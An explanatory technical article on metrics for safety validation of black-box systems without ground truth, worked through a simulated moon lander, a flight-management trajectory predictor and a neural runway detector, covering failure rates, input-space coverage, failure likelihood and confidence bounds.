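# Safety validation metrics that need no ground truth: failure rate, input-space coverage and failure likelihood

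## What a tester can and cannot know after a validation run

Safety validation tests a complete system, usually in a simulator, to find out whether it operates safely in its intended environment. Engineers use it for systems whose failures can kill people or destroy property, such as aircraft software, driving software and ship controllers. They run the system on many inputs and record which ones make it fail. Several measures summarise the results. The failure rate is the share of tests that failed. Input-space coverage is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the tested inputs fill the space of possible inputs. The likelihood of a failure expresses how readily the failing input would come up in real use. A tester can compute all of these without the ground truth, which is the complete set of inputs on which the system would fail and which testers almost never have.

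### A list of inputs and verdicts

Most of this work treats the system under test as a black box, meaning the tester passes in an input and observes the resulting behaviour. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A neural network with millions of weights therefore counts as a black box even if the tester has all of them.

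An input can be a pair of numbers, such as an aircraft's distance from a runway and its approach angle, or a long sequence. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested the controller of a simulated moon lander by adding noise to its readings of horizontal position and orientation at each of 200 time steps. Each input is therefore a sequence of 400 numbers, and a test fails if the craft touches down outside the landing pad. A validation run on this lander produces a list of noise sequences, each marked pass or fail, and the testing budget limits how many there are.

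The failure set contains every input on which the system would fail, including those nobody has tried. From a run, a tester learns a few members of this set and a few inputs outside it. A tester cannot try every input, because the inputs are continuous and there are infinitely many of them. Even if each of the lander's 400 numbers could take only two values, there would still be more than 10^120 sequences to try.

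A tester cannot always assume that a system that passed a hard test would pass an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on eight open autopilots, the programs that steer self-driving cars. It also checked the assumption that a car that completes a manoeuvre from some starting state can complete it from every intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight autopilots violated these assumptions. For such a system, a pass is evidence about the input tested and much weaker evidence about similar inputs.

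Failures are also rare in mature systems, and every test takes simulator time. Delecki and colleagues estimated that the lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. They ran 2 billion landings, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core, to collect 1,000 failures by plain random sampling. That sample still left the rest of the failure set unidentified.

Suppose a tester draws inputs independently, with the frequencies of real use, and finds no failures. A system that fails on one input in 100 would pass 299 such tests in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 299 passes are decent evidence against a failure probability that high. Equally strong evidence against a failure probability of one in a million takes about 3 million passes. This calculation doesn't apply to an adaptive search, which chooses each test based on earlier results, because its tests are not independent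 draws. Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be of a system's safety when a search has found no failure.

Formal verification can prove mathematically that every possible behaviour of a system meets the requirement, but it scales badly. It also needs a model whose algorithms are visible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) deals with ships whose propulsion, navigation and collision-avoidance models may come from different suppliers as compiled code that hides the algorithms. A tester can still run such a system on a finite selection of inputs.

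### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, and Sitorus and colleagues use the same division.

Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system fail. On the lander, that means any noise sequence, however unlikely, that ends in a landing off the pad. Finding one failure proves that the failure set is not empty, but a search that finds none does not prove that the set is empty. Falsification is a good way to discover failure modes that the developers did not suspect. A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause or occupy one connected region of the input space.

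Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing input that is most likely to occur in real use. It requires an operational model, p(x), which is a probability distribution over the inputs the system would receive in operation. Delecki and colleagues modelled each of the lander's reading errors as a bell curve centred on zero, so small errors are common and large ones rare. The most likely failure is then the noise sequence with the highest density under this model among all those that make the lander miss the pad. A finite run can identify only the most likely of the failures it found. Some untested input may be a likelier failure, so the likelihood the tester reports is a lower bound on the true maximum.

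Failure probability estimation is the task of estimating the chance that a system fails on an input drawn from the operational model. Corso and colleagues tie this task to acceptance and certification, where someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that a method built for this task can also serve the other two, because it has to find failures and weigh them by their likelihood. The reverse doesn't hold, because a search that stops at its first failure completes falsification but reveals almost nothing about how often the system fails.

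According to Corso and colleagues, a tester may declare a system safe if an adequate exploration found no failure or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The tester needs a measure of coverage to judge whether the exploration was adequate, because finding no failure is weak evidence of safety if the search covered only a small part of the input space.

### What "no ground truth" means

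Here, "ground truth" means the complete failure set and, with it, the true failure probability, whereas in machine learning it usually means the correct answer for an individual example, such as the true label of a photograph. A tester without this knowledge of the failure set still needs a correct judgement on each test. Li and colleagues use the standard term "oracle" for whatever provides this pass or fail verdict. For the lander, the oracle simply compares the touchdown point with the edges of the pad. The tester can therefore be certain of every verdict in the run without knowing the verdict on any untested input.

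Oracles can be wrong, and Li and colleagues describe how this happens in tests of self-driving cars. In a false rejection, a crash is recorded as the autopilot's fault even though no car with the same brakes could have avoided it, for example because another vehicle cut in too sharply. In a false acceptance, the test is too lenient to distinguish good driving from bad. For example, a car may reach a green light at a speed and distance that let it through without any adjustment, so it passes whether its driving was careful or reckless. Wrong verdicts enter both the failure rate and the list of failures, and calculating these results cannot reveal the errors. *WM-Cov* (2026), a set of measures for driving tests in interactive simulation, therefore counts valid failures separately from invalid scenarios and from failures caused by the simulator.

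Likelihood measures also depend on an operational model, which testers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. Moss and colleagues stress that the values they report for the most likely failure and the failure probability depend largely on the choice of model. For example, a single sensor error might lie three standard deviations from zero on a bell curve. If the tester decides that the sensor is more accurate and halves the standard deviation, the density of the same error drops by a factor of about 360,000, even though the system and the test verdicts have not changed.

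Input-space coverage requires less information than the other two metrics. It depends on where the tests lie, so a tester who knows the bounds of the input space and can measure the distance between two inputs can compute it before running the system. Corso and colleagues recommend it when failures are extremely rare or there is no probability model. However, it gives no information about failure.

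| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | A pass/fail verdict on every test | What share of the tests in this run failed? |
| Input-space coverage | The tested inputs, the bounds of the input space and a distance between inputs; no verdicts | How well do the tests fill the space of possible inputs? |
| Failure likelihood | Verdicts and an operational model | Which of the failures found are most likely in real use? |
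| Estimated failure probability | Verdicts, an operational model and, if the tests did not follow that model, a correction for how the tester chose them | How likely is the system to fail on an input from real use? |

The failure rate and the estimated failure probability are easy to confuse because both are fractions of failing inputs. They estimate the same quantity only when the tester draws inputs independently from the operational model. An adaptive search that steers towards failures raises the failure rate even though the system is no less safe. One way to estimate the failure probability from such a run is to use importance weights, which weight each test by how much more or less often its input would occur in real use than in the search.

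### Measures that do need the truth

A tester cannot calculate some other common measures, such as the relative error of an estimated failure probability, because they require ground truth. Relative error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true probability, divided by the true probability. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the estimate is 1.2 in 1,000, the relative error is 0.2.

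Agreement with the true failure regions has the same problem on a larger scale. Moss and colleagues fit a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and uses the tests run so far to predict failure on untested inputs. They then measure the share of the input space on which the surrogate and the real system agree, which requires knowing whether the system fails on every input. The score can also be misleadingly high when failures are rare. If the failure set fills 1% of the input space, a surrogate that predicts no failures scores 0.99. Moss and colleagues computed the relative error and the agreement on artificial problems in which a formula defines the failure regions. They reported neither for a neural network that detects runways, because they had no access to its true failure boundaries.

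Researchers mostly use measures of this kind to grade search methods. They try a method on problems with known failures, see how closely its results match those failures, and then trust it to a degree on a system whose failures are unknown. Grading can take a lot of simulation, and the 520 days of lander simulations were used for this purpose. Delecki and colleagues tested whether the failures that a method generates resemble the true ones in kind and variety. They took 1,000 true failures for each of five test problems and drew a neighbourhood around each failure, reaching as far as its fifth-nearest neighbour among the others. Their coverage score is the share of true failures whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated sample. Their density score reflects how heavily the generated samples fall inside these neighbourhoods, and it can exceed 1 where true failures cluster tightly.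 Their coverage score measures how much of the failure set the search has found, whereas input-space coverage measures how much of the whole input space the tests have filled.

The lander results show that a method can have a high failure rate and still miss most of the true failures. Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods tested, uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. After training, 91% of the inputs it generated made the lander fail, but it reached only 3% of the true failures by the coverage score. The method that Delecki and colleagues propose trains a diffusion model (the type of model behind many image generators) to produce failures. It had a lower failure rate, 67%, but reached 88% of the true failures. Delecki and colleagues explain that adaptive stress testing optimises towards a single most likely failure, so it had learned to produce much the same bad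 landing repeatedly.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same scores for simulated traffic. Density and coverage again depend on a Monte Carlo estimate of the true failures, made from a large number of random simulations, while the failure rate depends only on the generated samples. Without such a reference set for the lander, a tester could have compared only the 91% and 67% failure rates, and the search that missed nearly all of the failure set would have looked better.

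## A flight-planning system: what the share of failing tests measures

The failure rate depends on how the tester chose the inputs as well as on the system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested one piece of aircraft software with four ways of choosing inputs. They ran it 5,000 times with each, and the failure rate ranged from 0% to 88%.

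### The trajectory predictor and its failures

A flight management system guides an airliner between airports along a series of map positions called waypoints. Its trajectory predictor turns a flight plan into a detailed path of straight lines and turns, which another part of the system uses to command the autopilot. Moss and colleagues tested the trajectory predictor of a commercial system still in development.

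Each input is a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. Four numbers describe each waypoint: its direction and distance from the previous one, and the direction and speed of the wind there. An input therefore has 48 numbers. In the operational model, each number has its own bell curve. For example, the distance between waypoints has a mean of 50 nautical miles and a standard deviation of 30. An expert chose the curves for the waypoints, and the curves for the wind came from weather observations.

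The oracle uses the fact that the length of a circular turn equals its radius multiplied by the angle turned. A test fails if the arc length in the predictor's output differs from this product by more than 10 ft. In one failure, two waypoints were only about 486 ft apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. Most passing plans had discrepancies far below the threshold. The average score for randomly sampled plans corresponds to about 0.17 ft, so a threshold of 5 ft or 20 ft would probably have produced much the same verdicts.

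The tests check only for errors in arc length. Moss's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, which includes the same study, defines three other kinds of error, including kinks and disconnected segments in the path. A predictor could have a low failure rate on arc length and a high one on any of these.

### Four failure rates for one system

| How the flight plans were chosen | Failures in 5,000 runs | Failure rate | First failure |
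|---|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | 0% | none |
| Random sampling from the operational model | 5 | 0.1% | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 0.48% | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 88% | run 61 |

The navigation database contains predefined departure, arrival and en-route procedures. The developers usually worked through all combinations of its waypoints. For comparison, Moss and colleagues sampled 5,000 routes from the database.

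The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, fits a new proposal distribution to the ones that came closest to failure, and draws the next batch from it. Moss and colleagues started it with waypoints a mean distance of 1 nautical mile apart, much closer together than in the operational model. Adaptive stress testing built flight plans one waypoint at a time, using a tree search in which more likely and more severe failures gave larger rewards.

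All four rates come from the same formula:

failure rate = (number of failing tests) / N

Here N is the number of tests. If the tester draws inputs independently from a proposal distribution q(x), the expected failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from q(x) is in the failure set. The failure set is a property of the system and was the same in all four experiments. The input distribution changed, so each experiment measured how often flight plans from a different distribution fall in that set. Rates of 0.1% from one distribution and 0.48% from another can both be correct.

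Of the four rates, only the 0.1% from random sampling estimates the failure probability, because only those inputs came from the operational model. When a search chooses the inputs, the rate measures how efficiently the search finds failures. Random sampling needed 1,000 runs per failure and adaptive stress testing needed 1.14. This measure is useful to engineers with slow simulators who want failing examples to study. Moss and colleagues accordingly use the failure rate as the main measure of falsification in their later work on Bayesian safety validation, and assess failure probability estimates separately.

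The failure rate under a search also depends on when the tester stops. At first, adaptive stress testing behaved much like random sampling. At about run 500 it began to exploit the failures it had found, and most later runs failed. A tester who had stopped at run 300 would have reported a far lower rate. With random sampling, more runs make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

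The database result is harder to interpret. It also comes from random sampling, but from stored routes instead of the expert's bell curves. Moss and colleagues use it as a stand-in for what they would expect in the real world, so there are two candidates for the operational model. One produced 5 failures and the other none, but this difference could be chance. If the failure probability were the same under both, all five failures would come from the same one about 6% of the time.

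A real difference is plausible, though. A bell curve with a mean of 50 nautical miles and a standard deviation of 30 puts two consecutive waypoints within 486 ft of each other in a few flight plans per 1,000, and routes that people design for aircraft probably contain such pairs less often. Moss and colleagues suggest that failures may be common because of how they set up the simulation. The estimate of 0.1% therefore describes the predictor under the expert's model, and an airline that flies only stored routes might see fewer failures.

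### How precise the estimate is

Five failures in 5,000 independent runs give an estimated failure probability of 0.1%, but so few failures leave the estimate uncertain. The exact 95% binomial interval is about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the true value could be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high. If the true probability were at the lower end, 5,000 runs would produce 5 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would produce 5 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

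When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the tester has seen. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. Five failures give a standard error of about 45% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100,000 runs at a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

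This matters when engineers want to know whether a repair worked. If they change the predictor and see 2 failures in 5,000 new random runs, the interval is about 0.005% to 0.14%. It overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the new runs are poor evidence of improvement. Replaying the five flight plans that failed before would test the repair better, although it would not give a new failure probability.

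If N independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which (1 − p)^N equals 0.05, or about 3/N. For the 5,000 database routes, the bound is 0.06%. It applies to routes drawn from the database in the same way but does not apply to flight plans that a pilot enters by hand.

The choice of formula can change the number of tests enormously. Corso and colleagues print a bound for the zero-failure case based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities:

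Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²)

Here P_fail is the failure probability and p₀ is the largest value the tester would accept. To rule out a failure probability of 0.1% at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, according to the exact binomial calculation. Setting the right-hand side of the printed bound to 0.05 gives about 1.84 million tests.

Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests because it has to hold for every average of this kind, including one near 50%, where results vary most from run to run. Results vary far less when failures are very rare, and the binomial calculation takes this into account. The difference grows as the target gets stricter, because the binomial requirement grows with 1/p₀ and the Hoeffding requirement with 1/p₀². For a target of one in a million, the binomial calculation requires about 3 million tests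 and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.84 trillion. A developer who used the Hoeffding bound to decide when to stop would conclude that testing was infeasible in cases where it is feasible but takes many tests.

Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian alternative, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure probability and updates it after each test. If every failure probability is equally plausible at the start, 5 failures in 5,000 runs give a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.23%, close to the exact binomial interval. With no failures, the upper bound is again about 3/N. The starting belief has more influence when it is strong and the failures are few.

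These intervals don't apply to the adaptive stress testing result, because its tests were not independent draws. An interval calculated from its 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs would be narrow, about 87% to 89%, but it would not estimate how often the predictor fails in use.

### When thousands of failures repeat one another

Many of the failures arose because two consecutive waypoints were identical. Moss and colleagues add that some failures may differ only slightly, because the search exploits failures it has already found. Flight plans on the same branch of the search tree share their opening waypoints. The search also reuses the best step found so far by inserting it halfway through new plans. Once a plan has failed, many later plans therefore repeat part of it.

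The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of the number of defects. The 4,394 failures could come from one programming error or from dozens, and the failure rate would be 88% either way. Testers who run software on many random inputs have the same problem when thousands of crashes come from a few bugs.

The extra failures did not reveal much worse behaviour either. On the logarithmic scale that Moss and colleagues use to score severity, the largest discrepancy that adaptive stress testing found was only about 22% larger than the largest among the five failures from random sampling.

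The search did, however, find some failures of a kind that the other methods missed, in which waypoints were close together but not identical. An engineer who saw only exact duplicates might think that deleting them would solve the problem, but close pairs would remain. For someone deciding what to repair, a new kind of failure is therefore more useful than many more failures of a known kind. Moss adds that duplicates don't always cause a failure, because the surrounding waypoints also matter.

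Engineers can identify repeated failures without reading 4,394 flight plans. Moss reports that the predictor's engineers received a set of failures as input files that replay exactly. They could repair the handling of duplicate waypoints and run the files again. If, for example, 95% of the failures disappeared, those would plausibly share a cause, and the engineers could investigate the remaining 5% next. The failure rate of a new search could stay high after such a repair, because the search would find the remaining kinds of failure instead.

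If four of five randomly sampled failures involved duplicate waypoints, that would suggest, with great uncertainty, that duplicate waypoints account for most of the failure probability. Such failures would be common in the sample because the operational model often produces them. A search, by contrast, may find many such failures only because it kept returning to them.

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the method is useful for locating errors when producing certified software and appears compatible with DO-178C, the standard used to approve aviation software. Locating errors doesn't require an estimate of how often they occur, so this argument doesn't depend on the 88%. Moss and colleagues likewise recommend the method for building confidence during development, in addition to the tests that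 certification requires.

### A higher rate with less likely failures

The cross-entropy method had almost five times the failure rate of random sampling, but its failures were far less likely to occur in use. Moss and colleagues report the likelihood of each method's failures relative to those from random sampling. The figure is 13.1 for adaptive stress testing and 4.5 × 10^−161 for the cross-entropy method.

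The formula Moss and colleagues give for this comparison doesn't fit the results. It divides the mean log-likelihood of one method's failures by the mean log-likelihood of the failures from random sampling. A plot in Moss's thesis shows log-likelihoods between about −700 and −200, so the ratio would be between about 0.3 and 3.5. Because the log-likelihoods are negative, the formula would also give likelier failures a lower score, whereas Moss and colleagues state that values above one mean a higher likelihood.

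The reported values make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. If so, a typical failure from adaptive stress testing was about 13 times as likely as one from random sampling, a difference of 2.6 in log-likelihood. That is modest for inputs of 48 numbers, because two flight plans drawn at random from the operational model usually differ by more. The comparison also uses only five randomly sampled failures.

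The result for the cross-entropy method is much clearer. Its log-likelihood was lower by about 369, so its failures belong to a part of the failure set that the operational model almost never reaches. If a tester estimated the failure probability by applying importance weights to these 24 failures, the estimate would be practically zero, which is badly wrong given that random sampling puts the probability near 0.1%.

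### One rate for many operating conditions

Even a rate from proper random sampling combines situations that may carry very different risks. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, raises this objection to safety claims based on the number of miles a self-driving car has covered. Such claims treat every mile as equally risky. A developer could collect most of the miles on quiet motorways and report a low accident rate that would not hold in a city. Popov proposes dividing use into operating conditions, such as types of road and weather, and estimating the risk in each one:

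failure probability = sum over conditions of (share of use in the condition × failure probability in the condition)

His invented example has five driving conditions, with expected accident probabilities between 0.13% and 0.66% per mile. If the car drives 10% of its miles in the worst condition and 40% in the safest, the overall probability is about 0.23% per mile. Swapping these two shares raises it to about 0.39%, even though the car is the same.

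Popov then supposes that a fleet drives 500 more miles without an accident, and asks how confident an assessor should be that the accident probability is at most 0.2% per mile. Confidence was 41% before these miles. Pooling all miles raises it to 56%, but keeping the conditions separate lowers it to 36%. Conservative Bayesian inference, a pooled method designed to err on the side of caution, gives 54%.

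The 500 accident-free miles reduced confidence because they included far more driving in the worst condition than the assessor had expected. This raised that condition's estimated share of future use from 10% to about 23%, which outweighed the fall in its expected accident probability from 0.66% to 0.47%. The higher share depends on treating the 500 miles as evidence about where the cars will drive in future. If the testers deliberately chose difficult roads, the miles are poor evidence about that, and the drop in confidence would be an artefact.

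The method also assumes that results in one condition provide no information about the others. Popov acknowledges that this may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. He replies that pooling makes the opposite assumption, that a mile in any condition is equally good evidence about all of them, and he finds this harder to defend.

Despite his objection, the pooled rate is a sound estimate of the overall failure probability if both the tests and real use follow the operational model. It becomes misleading when the mix of conditions changes. For the trajectory predictor, the frequency of closely spaced waypoints could differ greatly between users. Suppose they occur in 0.5% of flight plans, and the predictor fails on 20% of those plans and on no others. The pooled failure probability is then 0.1%. It would be 1% for an operator with closely spaced waypoints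 in 5% of its plans, and zero for an operator that never has them.

The overall failure rate depends on how often each condition appears in the tests, so a tester can report the number of tests and failures in each condition. Readers can then weight those results by how often they expect to meet each condition. However, each condition has fewer tests, so the bound on its failure rate is looser. If a tester divides 5,000 failure-free runs equally among ten conditions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6% in each condition, compared with 0.06% for all the runs together. A developer who needs a tighter bound can run more tests in the conditions that matter most to the intended users.

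## A runway detector: reading every measure from one run of 999 tests

The study of the trajectory predictor used random sampling to estimate the failure probability and a separate search to collect failures. In 2023, Moss and colleagues did both in a single run of 999 tests on a neural network that detects runways, using a method they call Bayesian safety validation. The same tests also gave them the input-space coverage and the most likely failure.

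### The detector and its inputs

The detector is a prototype network that uses a picture from a forward-facing colour camera to predict where the runway's corners are. An autonomous aircraft would use the corners to estimate its position while landing. Xwing, a San Francisco company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work.

Each test has two inputs, the glide slope (the angle at which the aircraft descends towards the runway, from 1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The flight simulator X-Plane draws the view from that position, and the test fails if the detector misses the runway. The test still passes if the detector finds the runway but puts its corners in the wrong places, even though this would give the aircraft a wrong estimate of its position. Weather, time of day, roll angle and the choice of airport were not inputs,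 so the tests don't measure their effect.

In the operational model, the glide slope follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of glide slopes lie between 2 and 4 degrees. The distance follows half a bell curve that peaks at the runway and has a scale of 1 nautical mile. Moss and colleagues chose this shape because detecting the runway matters more as the aircraft gets closer. Each input drawn from this model therefore represents a single moment when the aircraft needs to see the runway, rather than a whole approach.

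### How the method chooses its tests

Each test of the detector has only two possible results, "found" or "missed". The cross-entropy method needs a measure of how close each test came to failure, so it is of little use here. Bayesian safety validation fits a surrogate model to the results, uses it to choose three new tests, runs them in the simulator and fits the surrogate again. After 333 rounds, it has run 999 tests.

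The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs behave alike. Moss and colleagues set the correlation between two inputs at a distance r from each other to

correlation = e^(−r/0.905)

The correlation is about 0.9 at a distance of 0.1, 0.33 at a distance of 1, and below 0.04 at a distance of 3. A test result therefore affects nearby predictions much more than distant ones. For every input x, the surrogate gives a prediction f̂(x) between 0 (pass) and 1 (failure) and a standard deviation σ̂(x), which is small near existing tests and large in the gaps between them. Before the first test, the prediction is 0.5 everywhere.

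A different rule selects each of the three tests in a round. The first rule explores uncertainty. It picks the input with the largest value of

σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt))

where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. In early rounds, the factor containing p(x) directs the tests towards likely inputs. Its influence fades as the exponent shrinks. If α is 1, an input with a tenth of another's density counts a tenth as much in round 1, 79% as much in round 10 and 98% as much in round 100. Late in the run, this rule fills gaps wherever they are.

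The second rule refines the boundary between predicted passes and predicted failures. It picks the input with the largest value of

[f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt))

The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest, at 0.25, where the prediction is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 where the prediction is 0.1 or 0.9. Most of these tests therefore lie along the edge of a predicted failure region, starting with the most likely parts of that edge.

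The third rule samples predicted failures, which are inputs where f̂(x) + 0.1σ̂(x) is at least 0.5. It draws one of these inputs at random, with probability proportional to its operational density. Under this rule, the operational model's influence never decreases. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the rule draws more often where the prediction is closer to failure.

The rules depend on each other. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, boundary refinement alone misestimated the failure probability by 94%, because without exploration it settles on a single region.

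After the last round, the tester estimates the failure probability without running the detector again. Moss and colleagues laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the input space, took the surrogate's prediction at each point and calculated

estimated failure probability = Σ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here ĝ(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate's prediction at grid point xᵢ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of the operational model's weight that falls on predicted failures. Testing all 250,000 points in the simulator would be slow, but the surrogate's predictions take little compute.

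The 999 tests affect this estimate only through the surrogate, so a search that finds many failures doesn't inflate it the way it does the failure rate. Errors come from places where the surrogate mispredicts the detector's behavior. For example, the surrogate would predict that a small failure region surrounded by passing tests is safe, so the estimate would leave it out.

### Four results from the same tests

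| Measure | Result | Calculated from | Would a new operational model change it, with the same tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 57.2% (571 of 999) | Verdicts | No |
| Estimated failure probability | 0.0058 | Surrogate and operational model | Yes |
| Input-space coverage | 0.681 | Positions of the tests | No |
| Density at the most likely failure found | 0.02 | Failing inputs and operational model | Yes |

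The failure rate is about 100 times the estimated failure probability because of the rules that chose the tests. If nearly all of the third rule's 333 tests failed, and so did about half of the tests that the second rule placed along the boundary, these two rules would account for about 500 of the 571 failures.

The failure probability is low because the detector fails mostly on inputs that the operational model rarely produces. The model's density at a glide slope of 5 degrees and a distance of 2 nautical miles is about 1/19,000 of its density at 3 degrees and half a nautical mile. A failure region can therefore fill much of the grid but add little to the failure probability, which may well be the case here. In an artificial problem that Moss and colleagues built with a failure region shaped like the detector's, a third of uniformly drawn tests failed.

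A tester who drew 999 inputs at random from the operational model would expect about 6 failures, and would need roughly 98,000 tests to collect 571. With six failures, the estimated failure probability would have a standard error of about 40% of its value. The grid formula provides no comparable error bar. Moss and colleagues report that their estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but an estimate can settle on a wrong value if the surrogate keeps missing the same failures.

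The figure of 0.02 is a density per degree and per nautical mile, not a probability. A patch 0.1 degrees wide and 0.1 nautical miles long around the most likely failure has a probability of about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The highest density in the operational model is about 0.63, so this failure is about a thirtieth as likely as the most typical input. A glide slope 1.3 degrees off the nominal 3 degrees just before the runway would have the same density, as would a 3-degree glide slope 2.6 nautical miles out.

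This density also provides a rough check on the failure probability. Inputs with a density of 0.02 or less have a total probability of about 3% under the operational model. If no untested failure is more likely than the most likely one found, all failures are among these inputs, so the failure probability cannot exceed about 3%. The estimate of 0.58% is below this limit, whereas an estimate of 10% would have meant that either the surrogate was wrong or the search had missed more likely failures.

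Coverage would be 1 if every point of a reference grid had a test on it. This run scored 0.681, lower than the 0.774 that evenly spaced tests scored on artificial problems with two inputs, because the search concentrated on likely glide slopes. Coverage weights every part of the input space equally, so a gap around 7 degrees and 4 nautical miles lowers it as much as an equally large gap around 3 degrees near the runway, although only the second could noticeably affect the estimated failure probability. A tester needs a plot of the tests to see which kind of gap a run has left.

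### Which failures to fix first

Moss and colleagues plotted a histogram of the log-likelihoods of the 571 failures, where a failure's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the operational density at that input. The most likely failure has a log-likelihood of about −3.9. A failure at 5 degrees and 2 nautical miles would have about −10.4, and one at 7 degrees and 4 nautical miles about −40. Densities in this input space vary by a factor of more than 10^17, so a histogram of the densities themselves would put nearly all the unlikely failures in one bar.

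The histogram peaks towards the likely end. Moss and colleagues conclude that the search found failures worth fixing first, before deployment. Fixing the most likely failures first makes sense for a system with yes-or-no verdicts, because developers can't rank its failures by severity. If two failure regions are the same size but one has ten times the probability density, fixing that one removes ten times as much failure probability.

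However, the peak depends partly on how the search chose its tests. All three rules include the operational density, and the third draws predicted failures in proportion to it. Each bar therefore shows how many failing tests the search placed at that likelihood. If Moss and colleagues had tested the same detector on an evenly spaced grid, far more of the failures in the histogram would have come from unlikely inputs.

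The histogram doesn't represent the failures that would occur in operation either. The first two rules give less weight to likelihood as the run goes on, so they add failures that would almost never occur there. If half of the failures in the histogram had a log-likelihood above −6, the proportion among runways missed in operation could still be different.

A tester could use the same data to better estimate how failures would be distributed in operation. Once the surrogate is accurate, the third rule's draws approximate the failures that would occur in operation, so a histogram of its later failures would be more representative. The tester could also take all the grid points where the surrogate predicts failure and weight each one by its operational density.

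The second option also helps developers decide which failures to fix first. Moss and colleagues found several separate failure regions. By adding up the weighted grid points in each one, developers could estimate how much of the 0.0058 comes from that region and how much a repair could remove. The density at a single failing input doesn't provide this information because it doesn't account for the size of the surrounding region.

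### How much depends on the operational model

The failure probability depends strongly on the assumed spread of glide slopes. Suppose a detector fails when, and only when, the glide slope is more than 1.5 degrees away from the mean of 3 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, that limit is three standard deviations from the mean, and the failure probability is 0.27%. With a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, the limit is only 2.1 standard deviations away, and the failure probability rises to 3.2%, about twelve times as high. With a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, it falls to about 0.02%.

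The detector fails on the same inputs in all three cases. The failure probability changes so much because the failures lie in the tails of the bell curve, where a small change in the curve's width has a large effect. If a system failed on typical glide slopes, its failure probability would depend much less on the standard deviation, but the system would be too unreliable to use.

Moss and colleagues recommend learning the operational model from recorded flights, which helps but takes many flights. If an engineer measures the glide slope on 100 approaches and finds a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.44 to 0.58 degrees. The hypothetical detector's failure probability would be about 0.06% at the lower end of that interval and about 1% at the upper end.

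This calculation also assumes that glide slopes follow a bell curve. If they do, fewer than one approach in 300 is more than 1.5 degrees off, so 100 approaches would probably include none. The recordings would therefore barely test the assumption in the region where the detector fails. If gusts or late corrections made large deviations more common than they would be under a bell curve, the true failure probability could be well above 1%.

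A developer can check how much the choice of operational model matters without running the simulator again. The surrogate's map of predicted failures can stay the same, so the developer only needs to recalculate the sum over the 250,000 grid points with each new model's densities. The developer could then report the failure probability under several plausible models. However, the surrogate may be less accurate under a wider model, which gives more weight to glide slopes that the search tested sparsely. In that case, the developer can run more rounds with the wider model.

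### From an estimate to a certificate

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains how an estimate like this could support the approval of an aircraft. The applicant first lists the conditions in which the system will operate and their expected proportions. A hazard analysis then sets a maximum failure probability for each function. In the paper's example, the limit is 1 in 10,000 approaches for failing to detect a runway and 1 in a billion for an erroneous pitch angle, which could be catastrophic. The detector does not control the aircraft directly, and conventional subsystems monitor its output. According to the paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient for certification.

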